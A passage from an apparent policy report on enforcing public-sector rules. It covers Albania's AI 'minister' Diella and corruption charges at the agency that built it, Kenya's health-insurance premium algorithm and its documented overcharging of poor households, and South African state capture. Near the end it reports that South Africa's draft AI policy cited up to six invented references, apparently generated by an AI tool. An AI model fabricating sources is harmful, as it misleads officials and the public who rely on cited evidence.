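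All 728 closures were in five of Kenya's 47 counties, more than half of them in Nairobi. In August KMPDC closed another 158 of the 288 facilities it inspected in Nairobi, as Njaaga (2025) reports in *KMPDC closes 158 health facilities in Nairobi over patient safety risks*. KMPDC closed more than a third of the facilities in one round and more than half in the next, which looks more like a crackdown than the pilot's cycle of scores, warnings and return visits. But the inspectors may have gone first to places they already suspected.

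The number of closures is also a poor measure of enforcement. Clinics may reopen, as many did during the pilot, and the count does not show whether inspectors spared clinics with powerful owners.

Kenya's experiment shows that a licensing mandate can work in a weak state. Kenya had inspected 4 percent of its clinics a year and closed bad ones slowly, but a public checklist, regular visits and a credible enough threat of punishment still made clinics safer. Punjab's experiment shows that such a mandate fails when a politician can call off the punishment. A government that wants to license AI suppliers could copy Kenya's checklist fairly easily, but it would also have to give the power to suspend a licence to someone the supplier's friends cannot transfer or dismiss.

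## Albania: tender-rigging charges at the agency that built the AI minister

Albania's Special Structure against Corruption and Organised Crime (SPAK) has its own prosecutors and investigators, whom a supplier's friends in government cannot easily transfer or dismiss. In December 2025 SPAK accused the leaders of the state's IT agency of rigging tenders for favoured firms. Three months earlier, the government had given a ministerial post to an AI assistant that the agency had built, and had promised that it would help end corruption in public tenders.

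No court has ruled on the charges. Unlike the earlier cases, this one has no lottery or comparison group, so it cannot be used to measure how well any control works. If the charges are true, though, the case shows in some detail how a supplier's allies can get around the controls on what a government buys.

### From chatbot to minister

The National Agency for Information Society, or AKSHI, is under the prime minister's authority. It runs e-Albania, the portal where citizens get documents and services, and many of the government systems behind it. In January 2025 it added a chatbot called Diella, from the Albanian word for sun, to help people find the right service. AKSHI wrote the scripts that guide the answers, and Microsoft supplied language models developed by OpenAI.

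On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would become minister for public procurement. It would help make Albania a country where tenders were "100% free of corruption", according to *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) by the law firm Akin. Akin notes that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, so the appointment looked symbolic. A presidential decree put Rama in charge of setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human held the authority.

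*Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes four jobs planned for Diella. Diella would help draft the description of what the government needs, specify who may bid, set the maximum price, and check that bidders' documents are complete and valid. A human procurement expert would review each recommendation before it became official.

The government had not carried out this plan by late 2026. Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, which summarises a *New York Times* report, says that in practice Diella helps people apply for services online. Early in 2026 Rama said the government was "in an advanced process" of handing procurement to AI, according to Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government news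 item, reports that the economy minister later gave autumn of the following year as the target. In November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building the new system and that Diella was being prepared for it.

Koha also reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the government's own timetable.

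### What the prosecutors allege

SPAK announced the case on 16 December 2025 and named eight people. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and deputy director, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj (also spelled Beqiri), of leading the group. Both evaded arrest at the time.

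Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* reports that SPAK was examining 12 tenders, mostly for maintaining the servers of important state bodies, and suspected that bidders had dictated the criteria. A firm that writes the criteria can require certificates or experience that it has and its rivals lack. Prosecutors also accuse three other businessmen of helping through fictitious invoices and sham participation, which makes a tender look competitive when officials have already chosen the winner.

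The opposition Democratic Party considers one purchase suspicious, an upgrade of the civil registry with a ceiling of €3.8 million. The party claims that AKSHI first cancelled the tender for lack of suitable bids. It says that in October 2024 the agency declared Beqiraj's company, Soft & Solution, the winner at €3.1 million and disqualified two other companies. The same facts could also fit an honest tender with weak bids, and the party has an obvious interest in embarrassing the government.

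A firm that loses a rigged tender can appeal and has a strong reason to do so. Prosecutors allege that the group answered such appeals with threats and violence. They suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to force the withdrawal of appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports this from an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of journalists. The deputy head of criminal investigation in the Tirana police is also charged, so a threatened bidder might reasonably have hesitated to go to the police.

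Investigators questioned about 25 AKSHI officials, mainly members of the committees that evaluate bids and review complaints. Being questioned does not mean that these officials were accused of wrongdoing. But a complaints committee made up of the agency's own staff would be unlikely to stop a scheme run by their director. Albanian press accounts of the entrepreneur's testimony raised similar doubts about the national Public Procurement Commission, an appeals body outside the agency.

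Prosecutors also suspect that Karçanaj took a share. Alfapress's *"Wine boxes" filled with 100, 200 and 500 euro banknotes* lists the alleged benefits as €200,000 from a former colleague, wine boxes full of cash, and three properties connected to people around the two businessmen. The former colleague, once a deputy director and now an important witness, has testified that Karçanaj gave the orders. A court will have to consider whether the witness has a reason to shift the blame.

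### Seizures, arrests and continuing payments

In April 2026 SPAK seized at least 52 assets worth €40 million from six people under investigation, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Seizes €40 Million in Assets in Expanding AKSHI Investigation*. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the Special Court of Appeals later overturned part of the prosecutors' requests. The sum still frozen may therefore be smaller. By then the investigation covered 19 tenders, for which the agency was prepared to pay at most about €59 million in total. Nobody has established how much of that was overcharging.

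French police arrested Beqiraj in July after a light aircraft he was flying entered restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant. Albanian police caught Agasi in the port city of Durrës on 26 August.

Albanian prosecutors can charge and detain suspects long before they send a case for trial. In mid-August IntelliNews reported that SPAK had indicted none of the accused. *Skandali tek AKSHI/ Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026) reports that Karçanaj, still under investigation, appeared before the prosecutors again on 6 October. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN, 2026) says SPAK accuses Agasi of extending his influence into AKSHI, the police and the intelligence service. Prosecutors were still examining his contacts abroad in November, according to *Dosja Agasi-Hyseni* (2026).

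SPAK moved faster against the former deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, in a separate corruption case. Kosova.Today's *SPAK dërgon në gjykatë dosjen ndaj ish-zv kryeministres Balluku* (2026) reports that SPAK sent the file on Balluku and 27 other defendants to court on 16 November.

In February 2026 Albanian media reported, citing public spending records, that companies connected to the suspects had kept receiving government money after the charges. Some of the money may have been for work already done, and a government cannot abruptly stop maintaining its servers. But loss of business is part of F, the penalty in the enforcement condition, and here it did not follow quickly. A ministry that depended on one supplier's AI system would find it just as hard to stop paying.

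### Which rules applied to Diella

No AI safety mandate covered Diella when it became a minister. Albania had a methodology of technical standards for AI, but it was only advisory, according to *AI and Human Rights* (2025) by AHC and SCIDEV, two Albanian civil society organisations. The laws on electronic government and public procurement contained no mechanism for overseeing AI, assigning responsibility for its errors or assessing its impact. AKSHI therefore did not have to test Diella against any AI standard or submit it to an outside AI inspector.

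Rama has promised that Diella will be auditable and traceable at every step, and that committees will still make the final decision. An audit trail would be useful if the government named an auditor and said what happens after a bad result. IntelliNews found in August that the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

The government has since drafted an AI law, which it calls "fully aligned" with the EU's AI Act. Politiko, an Albanian news site, reports that the draft provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new systems under official supervision, and simpler paperwork for small companies. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention evaluating public tenders, the job for which Rama made Diella a minister. Unless Albania adds this use to its own list, the strictest requirements may not apply to such systems.

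Politiko also describes AKSHI as becoming the "brain" of AI in Albania. If the final law gives the agency a supervisory role, it could inspect Diella, which it built. Albania signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the treaty binds a country only after ratification.

For now, AKSHI, which built Diella, and the prime minister, who has authority over AKSHI and announced the minister, are best placed to enforce any promise about it. Alba Brojka's *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (2026), written for the European Movement in Albania, similarly concludes that the ambition has outrun the legal, institutional and technical foundations.

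### Could software have stopped the alleged scheme?

AI could remove some of the discretion that the alleged scheme relied on. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports Rama's plan for a virtual file on every company, drawn from more than 40 public registers. Bidders would no longer have to collect certificates, so an official could less easily disqualify a rival over a missing one. Software that compared thousands of tenders might also detect criteria that only one firm could meet.

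It would do less to prevent the other steps. If a favoured firm dictates the criteria and an official enters them, a program that scores the bids correctly will choose that firm, and its audit trail will show that it followed the rules. The human expert who reviews each recommendation may belong to the same network. A program also cannot protect rival firms from threats. Some of AKSHI's tenders were state secrets, according to Tirana Times, so a promise to publish every notice in EU formats might not cover them.

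The *New York Times*, as summarised by Alfapress, asked whether somebody could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption. There is no evidence that anyone has tampered with Diella, and OCCRP found that its development was not among the suspect tenders. But whoever can change the system's instructions could favour a bidder without altering any paperwork, and only an outsider with access to the system would be likely to notice.

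### The government's defence

Rama said of the charges that "we have to wait and see", and the governing majority welcomed the prosecutors' actions. An academic interviewed by the *New York Times* pointed out that the government had not interfered in the investigation. This counts in the government's favour, since politicians in Punjab were able to protect absent doctors from much milder penalties.

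Rama also argues that one scandal misrepresents the whole system. According to his figures, contracts negotiated without prior publication fell from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. In 2025, 23 percent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 percent in the EU. SIGMA, a joint EU and OECD programme that assesses public administration, gave Albanian procurement 81 points out of 100, the highest score in the region. Scan TV's *Procurement with AI, the government launches the project for the new system* also reports his claim that Albania averages 3.7 bidders per procedure, against 3.2 in the EU.

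The fall in direct awards is progress if the figures are right. But the figures record whether a competition took place, and SPAK alleges that AKSHI staged competitions whose winners it had already chosen. Sham bidders would improve two of these statistics by raising the average number of bids and reducing the share of contracts with a single bid. The 2.4 percent is also a share of procedures rather than money, so a few large direct awards would barely affect it.

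Gazment Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democratic Party's group in parliament, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy" when Rama presented it there in September 2025.

### Why the special prosecutors could act

According to the Tirana Times opinion article *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025), no oversight or security body other than SPAK appears to have detected the alleged scheme or dealt with it publicly. The internal committees worked for the agency, and the agency answered to the prime minister.

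SPAK's independence comes from constitutional amendments that parliament passed in 2016, after the European Union made justice reform a condition for opening membership talks. SPAK began work in 2019. Prosecutors elect most members of the council that appoints the special prosecutors, who serve a single nine-year term and so need not please a minister to be reappointed. The special prosecutors and their close relatives must accept checks on their bank accounts and communications. SPAK brings its cases before special courts and has its own investigators, the National Bureau of Investigation, so it could pursue a senior police officer without relying on that officer's colleagues.

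Albania had to build this independence inside the national state, whereas Brazil could use federal police to investigate its mayors. The EU supplies some of the pressure from above. Rama's government wants to join by 2030, and EU officials reported in November 2025 that the special prosecutors had "produced positive results in combating high-level corruption". Obstructing them would put membership at risk. A country without a similar incentive might set up the same institution and then deny it resources.

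Even SPAK has limits. It had to ask parliament, where Rama's party has a majority, for permission to arrest Balluku, though it would not need permission to arrest an agency director. Transparency International EU's *2025 rule of law brief albania* notes that SPAK's workload keeps growing and that it lacks staff and premises. SPAK also prosecutes crimes, often years after they happen. If a supplier skipped the safety tests in its contract without bribing or threatening anyone, it might have committed only a breach of contract, and the buyer would have to enforce the contract.

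The buyer in an AI purchase could well be AKSHI. Euronews Albania's *Tender opened for AI project linked to EU integration* reports that the agency has already opened a tender, with a ceiling of about €2.6 million, for AI to help bring Albanian law into line with EU law. That tender may have been honest. But if the methods SPAK alleges were used in an AI purchase, a favoured firm could help write the safety tests it would later have to pass, and a rival who spotted a defect could be frightened into silence. The officials who chose the firm would then sign off its test results. A safety clause in an AI contract therefore depends on both the process that awards the contract and the agency that administers it.

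## Kenya: the algorithm that sets health insurance premiums

Albania's AI minister had not evaluated a tender by late 2026, but Kenya's government has used an algorithm since October 2024 to set the health insurance premiums of millions of households. The Ministry of Health bought the computer system behind the algorithm without competitive bidding. The government has kept the system running, although consultants found serious faults in the algorithm before the launch and the Auditor-General later found serious faults in the contract.

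### From a roof and a radio to a premium

The Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced the National Health Insurance Fund (NHIF), which dated from 1966 and was deeply in debt. By 2023 only about a quarter of Kenyans had any health cover, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026). Most of those covered had salaried jobs, and a few informal workers paid a flat 500 shillings (about $4) a month for cover. A law passed in 2023 made registration compulsory and set the contribution at 2.75 percent of household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month.

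About 83 percent of Kenyan workers are in the informal economy and have no payslip to prove their income. For these households SHA uses a proxy means test, a formula that estimates income from visible things such as the roof, the toilet or a radio. Economists at the World Bank helped formalise the method in the 1990s, and governments have mostly used it to decide which families are poor enough to receive benefits. Kenya uses it to decide how much nearly everyone without a salary must pay for health insurance.

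Most of what the public knows about the formula comes from a joint investigation by Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian, published in May 2026 and summarised in Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). The formula is a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning. SHA fitted it to a 2021 government survey that recorded the possessions and spending of about 17,000 households. It has this form:

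log(consumption per person) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Each x is one of 43 facts about the household. It can be a number, such as the number of rooms in the house, or a yes-or-no fact, such as 1 if the family owns a radio and 0 if it does not. Each b is the weight the regression gives that fact, and b₀ is a starting value. Urban and rural households have separate sets of weights. The formula predicts consumption, the value of what a household uses, because people report their spending more reliably than their earnings.

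The formula predicts the logarithm of consumption, so each fact multiplies the estimate. If owning a radio had a weight of 0.10 (an invented figure, because SHA did not release the weights), it would raise predicted consumption by about 10.5 percent. SHA treats the prediction as income and charges 2.75 percent of it.

### A household charged for income it does not have

*Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, 2026) itemizes the prediction for a surveyed household that lived on 11,000 shillings a month. The listed items add a net 7,710 shillings, and the predicted total is 18,500, which is 68 percent too high.

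| Basis of the charge | Monthly payment (shillings) | Share of actual income |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income of 11,000 | 302.50 | 2.75% |
| Predicted income of 18,500 | 508.75 | 4.6% |
| Old flat fee | 500 | 4.5% |

The household would pay slightly more than under the old flat fee, which the reform was meant to improve on. SHA also asks informal households to pay a year's premium at once unless they arrange instalments. For this household, that would be 6,105 shillings, more than half of what it has to live on for a month.

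Mistakes like this are inherent in the method. If two families have the same iron roof, pit latrine and radio, but one has just lost its main earner, the formula still assigns both roughly the average income for such families, so it overestimates the poorer family's income and underestimates the other's. Across a whole population, a regression therefore tends to overestimate the incomes of the poorest people and underestimate those of the richest.

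Lighthouse Reports found that the formula also misses poverty more often in households that have electricity, are mostly female or have a head who finished secondary school. Households with electricity or more schooling are usually better off, so those that have become poor look richer on the form than they are.

### A contract without competition

The algorithm was part of a much larger purchase, a digital system to run the new insurance scheme and connect it to hospitals. The ministry awarded the contract in 2024 to a consortium led by Safaricom, Kenya's most profitable listed company. Nation's *The men controlling public systems with billions* reports that Apeiro, a company registered in the United Arab Emirates, holds 59.55 percent of the consortium, Safaricom 22.56 percent and Konvergenz Network Solutions 17.89 percent.

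Auditor-General Nancy Gathungu examined the purchase in her report to Parliament for the 2023–24 financial year, as described in *State sinks Ksh.104.8B into SHA system it neither owns nor controls* (Ndungu, 2025). The contract was worth 104.8 billion shillings, about $800 million. She found that the ministry had chosen the contractor without competitive bidding, which she considered a breach of the constitution, and had left the project out of its procurement plan and medium-term budget.

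The terms also worried Gathungu. The consortium keeps ownership of the system and all its intellectual property, and disputes go to arbitration in London. The consortium expects to collect 111 billion shillings over ten years from members' contributions, hospital claims and other charges, although no baseline survey supported that forecast. Part of the money comes from a 5 percent deduction from each health facility's claims, which she thought would raise the cost of care.

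Another clause limits what the state can do with the software. Capital FM's *Auditor General Exposes Sh104B SHA Scandal, Urges Parliament to Act* describes the contract as barring government health agencies from accessing or modifying the system. Ndungu quotes narrower wording, which forbids agencies to use their access to build a competing product. Even on the narrower reading, a government that wanted to replace a faulty system could not build on the one it had already paid for.

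Harry Kimtai, then the health ministry's top civil servant for medical services, replied that officials had reviewed Apeiro's documents and found everything in order, according to The Standard's *Safaricom-led consortium was vetted before approval, says PS Kimtai*. But Kimtai also said that Safaricom had submitted those documents. Health minister Aden Duale later said that the Digital Health Agency, a public body within the ministry, has custody of all government health systems. Even if so, that does not mean the agency owns them.

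Safaricom's chair, Adil Khawaja, also defended the deal. TechCabal's *Safaricom chair defends $800mn health contract amid conflict of interest fears* (2024) reports that opposition politicians had alleged a conflict of interest, saying Khawaja's law firm had played a role in the deal. Patronage depends on ties of this kind, but no court has upheld the allegation. The evidence for patronage is weaker in Kenya than in Albania, where prosecutors have brought charges.

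Gathungu told a Senate committee in March 2025 that she had found no "effectiveness or lawfulness" in the spending. Senators complained that her reports did not recommend specific prosecutions. She answered that it was now Parliament's job to act, and the committee's chair agreed. One senator wanted to terminate the contract, but a year later it was still in force.

### The warnings before the launch

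The government knew that the formula would make mistakes and had to choose which kind it preferred. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design for a US-funded consultancy, told the journalists that the designers could tune the formula to recognise poor households, and so undercharge some rich ones, or to recognise rich households, and so overcharge more of the poor.

According to Khaoya, the government prioritized assessing rich families accurately because a rich family that is billed too little will never report the mistake, whereas a poor family that is billed too much can appeal. The argument is coherent, but it relies on an appeals system that works for people who may already be ill and may have little time or money to pursue a complaint.

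SHA hired the data consultancy IDinsight to evaluate the formula in the months before the launch. The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026), which carries the full text of the investigation, quotes IDinsight's unpublished report. The consultants found the formula "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey behind it included too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and it predated several economic shocks. Without new data, they wrote, the system was "highly likely to miscalculate means", especially for poor families.

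With no new national survey to use, IDinsight recommended limiting the harm in the short term and giving people a way to contest unfair results. It also collected some of its own data and proposed a revised model. It gave its final verdict at the end of September 2024, days before the launch. It estimated that the changes would improve predictions for low-income households by 7 percent, but would not guarantee an overall improvement in time for the rollout.

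Unnamed sources told the journalists about other warnings. One said that the International Labour Organization and the World Bank had both cautioned that the formula would struggle with irregular incomes. A former United Nations employee said the UN had advised against using the system in its current form. Another source said that there was also resistance inside the ministry, and that pressure to go ahead came from "a very high place".

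That source also said the reform was rushed. Reforming the finances of a whole health system takes years, according to the source, but President William Ruto had made affordable care an election pledge and wanted it done in months. The source is anonymous, so the account deserves some caution, but it fits the dates. The government launched the scheme on 1 October 2024, with no time to test the changes IDinsight had just delivered.

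Money may have been another reason. An engineer who helped build the model told the journalists that officials asked for a "higher yield" after seeing how much revenue it would raise. SHA keeps what households pay, and the consortium's forecast income depends partly on contributions, so both would gain, at least on paper, if the formula's estimates were too high. Nobody has shown that anyone changed the weights for this reason, but the conflict of interest resembles the one in Gujarat, where the people who chose and paid the auditors wanted low pollution readings.

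Unlike Gujarat's auditors, IDinsight delivered a critical report even though SHA was its client. The weakness was that only SHA received the report, and SHA was free to go ahead despite it.

### How journalists rebuilt the formula

The government had published an outline of the formula in its official gazette in March 2024. The notice referred only to "household-specific and individual-specific indicators", without naming them. "It could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian," said Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals.

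In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked SHA for details of the algorithm under the Access to Information Act. SHA did not acknowledge the request, so the journalists complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered SHA to respond. In November SHA sent a ten-page document that listed the 43 variables, named the survey and gave the form of the regression, but left out the weights.

The journalists could estimate the weights themselves because they had the survey. Lighthouse Reports says they obtained it from the national statistics bureau, divided it into urban and rural households and fitted the regression to 80 percent of each group. They then predicted the consumption of the remaining 20 percent and compared their predictions with the survey's figures. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the work.

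The rebuilt formula explained 66 percent of the variation in consumption among urban households and 46 percent among rural ones, about as much as similar formulas in other countries. It was far less accurate for the poorest and wealthiest households. It overestimated the consumption of 80 percent of the poorest households and correctly estimated that of 16 percent, while it underestimated the consumption of more than 60 percent of the wealthiest. It placed about four in ten of the poorest 40 percent of households outside that group.

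Overestimating a household's income does not always raise its premium. The minimum premium of 300 shillings corresponds to an income of about 10,900, so a family with an income of 5,000 and a predicted income of 9,000 pays the minimum either way, although that is 6 percent of its actual income. The more useful figure is the share of low-income households that the formula put in the right income band, 54 percent.

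The journalists also rebuilt the version that IDinsight had proposed. It first sorts households into low, middle and high income, then places them in narrower bands, and also applies some fixed rules. For example, a household whose head is retired or out of work goes into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. This version did worse, classifying only 47 percent of low-income households correctly.

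The journalists were referring to this revised version when they wrote that more than half of poor households were significantly overcharged, including some that should have paid 300 shillings and were charged 800 or more. Lighthouse Reports is a little more cautious in its published methodology, where it writes that both versions overestimated the earnings of nearly half of low-income households. Either way, an error rate of about half is very high for a charge that can decide whether someone gets an operation. But the journalists' test of IDinsight's version may be too harsh, because they used the 2021 survey and the consultants had newer data.

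Lighthouse Reports acknowledges other limits of the replication. SHA may clean the data or adjust the results in ways it did not disclose. Real applicants fill in a form and may give false answers, though SHA says it tries to take the information from government databases. The journalists did not compare the formula with alternatives, such as a flat fee or free cover for everyone in the poorest districts, so their results do not show that another method would do better.

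### The Authority's defence

SHA did not answer the journalists' questions before publication, but issued a statement two days later. It argued that the old flat fee had been the unfair system, because someone earning 10,000 shillings paid 5 percent of their income while someone earning a million paid 0.17 percent. SHA also called proxy means testing a recognised international practice and said it had consulted universities, research institutions and development partners.

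The statement's main evidence was a breakdown of premiums, which Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. SHA said that 92 percent of informal households had monthly premiums of 850 shillings or less (45 percent between 300 and 500 shillings, and 47 percent between 501 and 850). Only 0.4 percent had to pay more than 3,500.

These figures are compatible with the replication. They show what SHA charges but not what the households earn. The family in the worked example, with a premium of 509 shillings, would belong to the 92 percent, and so would Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living near Nairobi's Dandora dump. The journalists report that when Nduta needed surgery on a broken leg, SHA asked for 7,800 shillings, a year's premium at 650 a month. Friends raised less than half, and the hospital sent Nduta home for a week before operating.

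A premium of 850 shillings is 2.75 percent of income for a household that earns about 30,900 shillings a month, but almost 8 percent for one that earns 11,000. SHA's breakdown implies that about 55 percent of informal households are now charged more than the old 500 shillings. Many of them may be able to afford it. SHA could show how many can by surveying a sample of members and publishing their real incomes beside the predicted ones, the same kind of check that engineers made on Indonesia's village roads.

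Two of SHA's other points are harder to assess. People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026) reports SHA's claim that it had incorporated advice from outside experts. But in November 2025, SHA told the journalists that it was using the original formula, without IDinsight's changes. SHA also said that some of the questions do not affect current premiums. If those questions are among the 43 it disclosed, the rebuilt formula differs from the real one by an amount that only SHA can determine.

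The defence is strongest on protection for the poorest. The government pays the whole premium for households that the social protection department has identified as destitute, and an instalment plan helps people with irregular incomes. Anyone may ask for a review. The journalists spoke to Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay while pregnant and appealed through the automated line. SHA turned the appeal down without giving a reason. Khaoya's argument for the design depends on the appeals process working well, though one case cannot show how well it works.

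### Which laws had any effect

When the system was launched, it was covered only by general laws on information, procurement and personal data. The Access to Information Act had the clearest effect, because outsiders could not have tested the formula against the survey without the Ombudsman's order under it. But the order came more than a year after the launch and required SHA to disclose the formula, but not to correct it.

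Procurement law led to an audit and a court case but not to the contract's cancellation. Senator Okiya Omtatah and two activists asked the High Court in September 2024 to stop the launch and annul the award. Justice Bahati Mwamuye ruled on 19 March 2026, according to People Daily's *High Court rules SHIF is legal but points out rollout irregularities* (2026). SHIF is the Social Health Insurance Fund, into which households pay their premiums.

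The judge partly disagreed with the Auditor-General. allAfrica's *Court Upholds Safaricom-Led Health-Tech Contract Terming Procurement Gaps Insufficient* reports that the ministry had lawfully used a procedure for exceptional circumstances, with the Treasury's approval. It had requested a proposal, evaluated it and negotiated. The judge found no proof of fraud or bad faith, but found that the ministry had not properly documented its reasons for limiting competition and had not been as open as such a large project required.

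The judge found that the government had fixed a launch date before enough people had registered and before the technology worked, and that patients had gone without dialysis and cancer treatment as a result. The judge held that this had violated the rights to health and dignity. Still, by early 2025 the scheme had registered more than 18.7 million people, and the judge thought that striking it down would cause a new disruption.

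The court instead ordered the ministry to adopt fair means testing for people without salaries, set up a public complaints mechanism and make the contract more transparent. The ministry had to file a plan within 90 days and then report every quarter for a year. This is the only binding order that addressed the formula's fairness, but it does not define fair means testing. IDinsight's report was still secret when the judge made the order, and the journalists published the report's contents about six weeks later.

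The third duty comes from section 31 of the Data Protection Act of 2019, which requires an impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in ways that put people's rights at high risk. A system that collects data on nearly every home in the country to set health insurance premiums seems a clear example. Kenyan courts have enforced this duty. In 2021 the High Court quashed the rollout of the Huduma identity card because the government had not done the assessment (Kenya Law, 2021). Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reports that a court later halted the card's successor for the same reason.

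The duty to carry out an impact assessment was probably the strongest legal tool available, but it seems to have played little part in this case. According to The Standard's *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules*, the petitioners argued that the necessary regulations were missing and that the contract award was unlawful. Neither the petition, as described there, nor the reported orders mention an impact assessment. The Katiba Institute, a legal organisation, brought the challenge in both identity card cases, so even a duty that courts take seriously depended on somebody outside government choosing to sue over it.

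### After the exposé

The scheme survived the revelations of May 2026. In July Ruto announced a plan to abandon a different means test, which set how much support university students received. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that Senator Boni Khalwale urged the president to apply the same reasoning to health insurance, but the government did not. Ruto's change of mind on universities shows that a means test can be reversed when the president wants it.

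Many people do not pay. In August, Kahenda reported in *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums* that registration had grown far faster than payment. The 32.2 million and 5 million are not directly comparable, because a household owes one premium however many of its members register. Few informal workers paid for insurance under the old system either. Unaffordable premiums probably explain some of the nonpayment, but the figures do not show how much.

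In his state of the nation address on 18 November, Ruto said 33.7 million people had registered, compared with about eight million under the old fund in 2022. allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) recounts his example of a small farmer who paid 840 shillings a month and had a 966,000-shilling kidney transplant covered in full. The insurance can be worth a great deal to members who can keep up their payments, so a wrong estimate that prices someone out is more serious. On 30 November the ministry was still publishing explanations of how contributions work.

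The checks on this system were largely accurate, but they did not bind anyone who could have stopped the launch. IDinsight predicted that the system would overcharge the poor, and the journalists' test found that it did. The Auditor-General said the purchase lacked competition and openness, and a judge who upheld the contract found fault with it on both points. SHA did not have to follow its consultants' advice, and Parliament did not have to act on the audit. The High Court could have stopped the system, but by the time it ruled, millions of people depended on it.

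## South Africa, Bangladesh and Nigeria: AI rules and the regulators meant to enforce them

Kenya began using its insurance algorithm before it had any law written for AI. South Africa, Bangladesh and Nigeria have all begun writing AI rules, but none appears to have had a binding AI safety mandate in force by late 2026. Their governments still have to decide who will enforce the rules, who will appoint and pay the enforcers, and how large the penalties will be. In South Africa, an inquiry into state-owned companies documented in detail what a patronage network can do with such decisions.

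### How a patronage network captured Transnet and Eskom

Raymond Zondo, then South Africa's deputy chief justice, led a commission of inquiry that began hearings in 2018 and published its findings in 2022. It investigated "state capture", the South African name for the influence the Gupta brothers gained over public appointments and contracts. The Guptas were businessmen close to Jacob Zuma, president from 2009 to 2018. The commission found that the family and its allies had influence over ministers, the boards of state companies and investigators, a much broader problem than one industry capturing one regulator. Zuma, the Guptas and executives the commission criticised have denied wrongdoing.

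The inquiry linked R57 billion of public spending to state capture. Nathan-Ross Adams, the founder of a technology law firm, writes in the opinion article *SA’s withdrawn AI policy had a State Capture design flaw* that nearly 97 percent of it went through Transnet, which runs the freight railways and ports, and Eskom, which generates most of the country's electricity.

The network first needed the right people in office. In December 2010 a Gupta-owned newspaper reported that Brian Molefe would be the next head of Transnet, about two months before the government announced his appointment. The cabinet refused to make Iqbal Sharma, who had business ties to a Gupta associate, chair of Transnet's board. But the board created a committee to oversee Transnet's largest purchases, and Sharma became the committee's chair.

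In March 2015, Eskom's board suspended four senior executives, including the chief executive. The next month Molefe moved from Transnet to run Eskom, and Transnet's finance chief followed. The Commission concluded that the suspensions had been planned to make room for people the Guptas preferred.

With these people in place, managers could avoid open competition. Transnet's rules allowed "confinement", a form of direct award, in special cases such as urgent purchases. In 2014 executives used it to order 100 locomotives from a Chinese manufacturer, although staff had first recommended a different supplier. That year Transnet also bought another 1,064 locomotives for R54.5 billion, after the board had approved R38.6 billion. The Commission found that executives had misled the board by telling it that the original estimate left out inflation and currency costs. At Eskom, managers paid a Gupta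 company R659 million in advance for coal when the company was short of money to buy a coal mine.

The network also depended on nobody stopping it. Adams quotes the Commission as writing that the captors had "hobbled law enforcement" and "weakened parliamentary oversight". A parliamentary committee opened a serious inquiry into Eskom only in 2017, years after the first press reports about the Guptas.

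The tax service, which might have traced the money, had meanwhile lost much of its ability to investigate. The Commission found that the consultancy Bain & Company had discussed restructuring the service with Zuma and the service's future head before Bain won the contract to do it. Bain apologised for its work there but denied knowingly supporting state capture.

None of this depended on changing procurement law. South Africa's constitution already required public purchasing to be fair, transparent and competitive, but the Guptas' allies controlled the people who applied the rules and, at Transnet, the purchasing committee itself.

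### An AI policy with invented references

South Africa's cabinet approved a Draft National AI Policy for public comment in spring 2026. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that the government published the draft on 10 April and gave the public two months to respond. The draft proposed a National AI Commission and an ethics board. Such a policy states the government's intentions, and binding suppliers would normally require legislation or contract terms.

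Within weeks the news site News24 found that some academic sources in the reference list did not exist. Solly Malatsi, the minister of communications and digital technologies, withdrew the draft on 26 April and said the failure was "not a mere technical issue". ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports up to six invented references, apparently produced by an AI tool. The department suspended two officials while it investigated. Malatsi's later explanation became the headline of Whitehead's article, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026).

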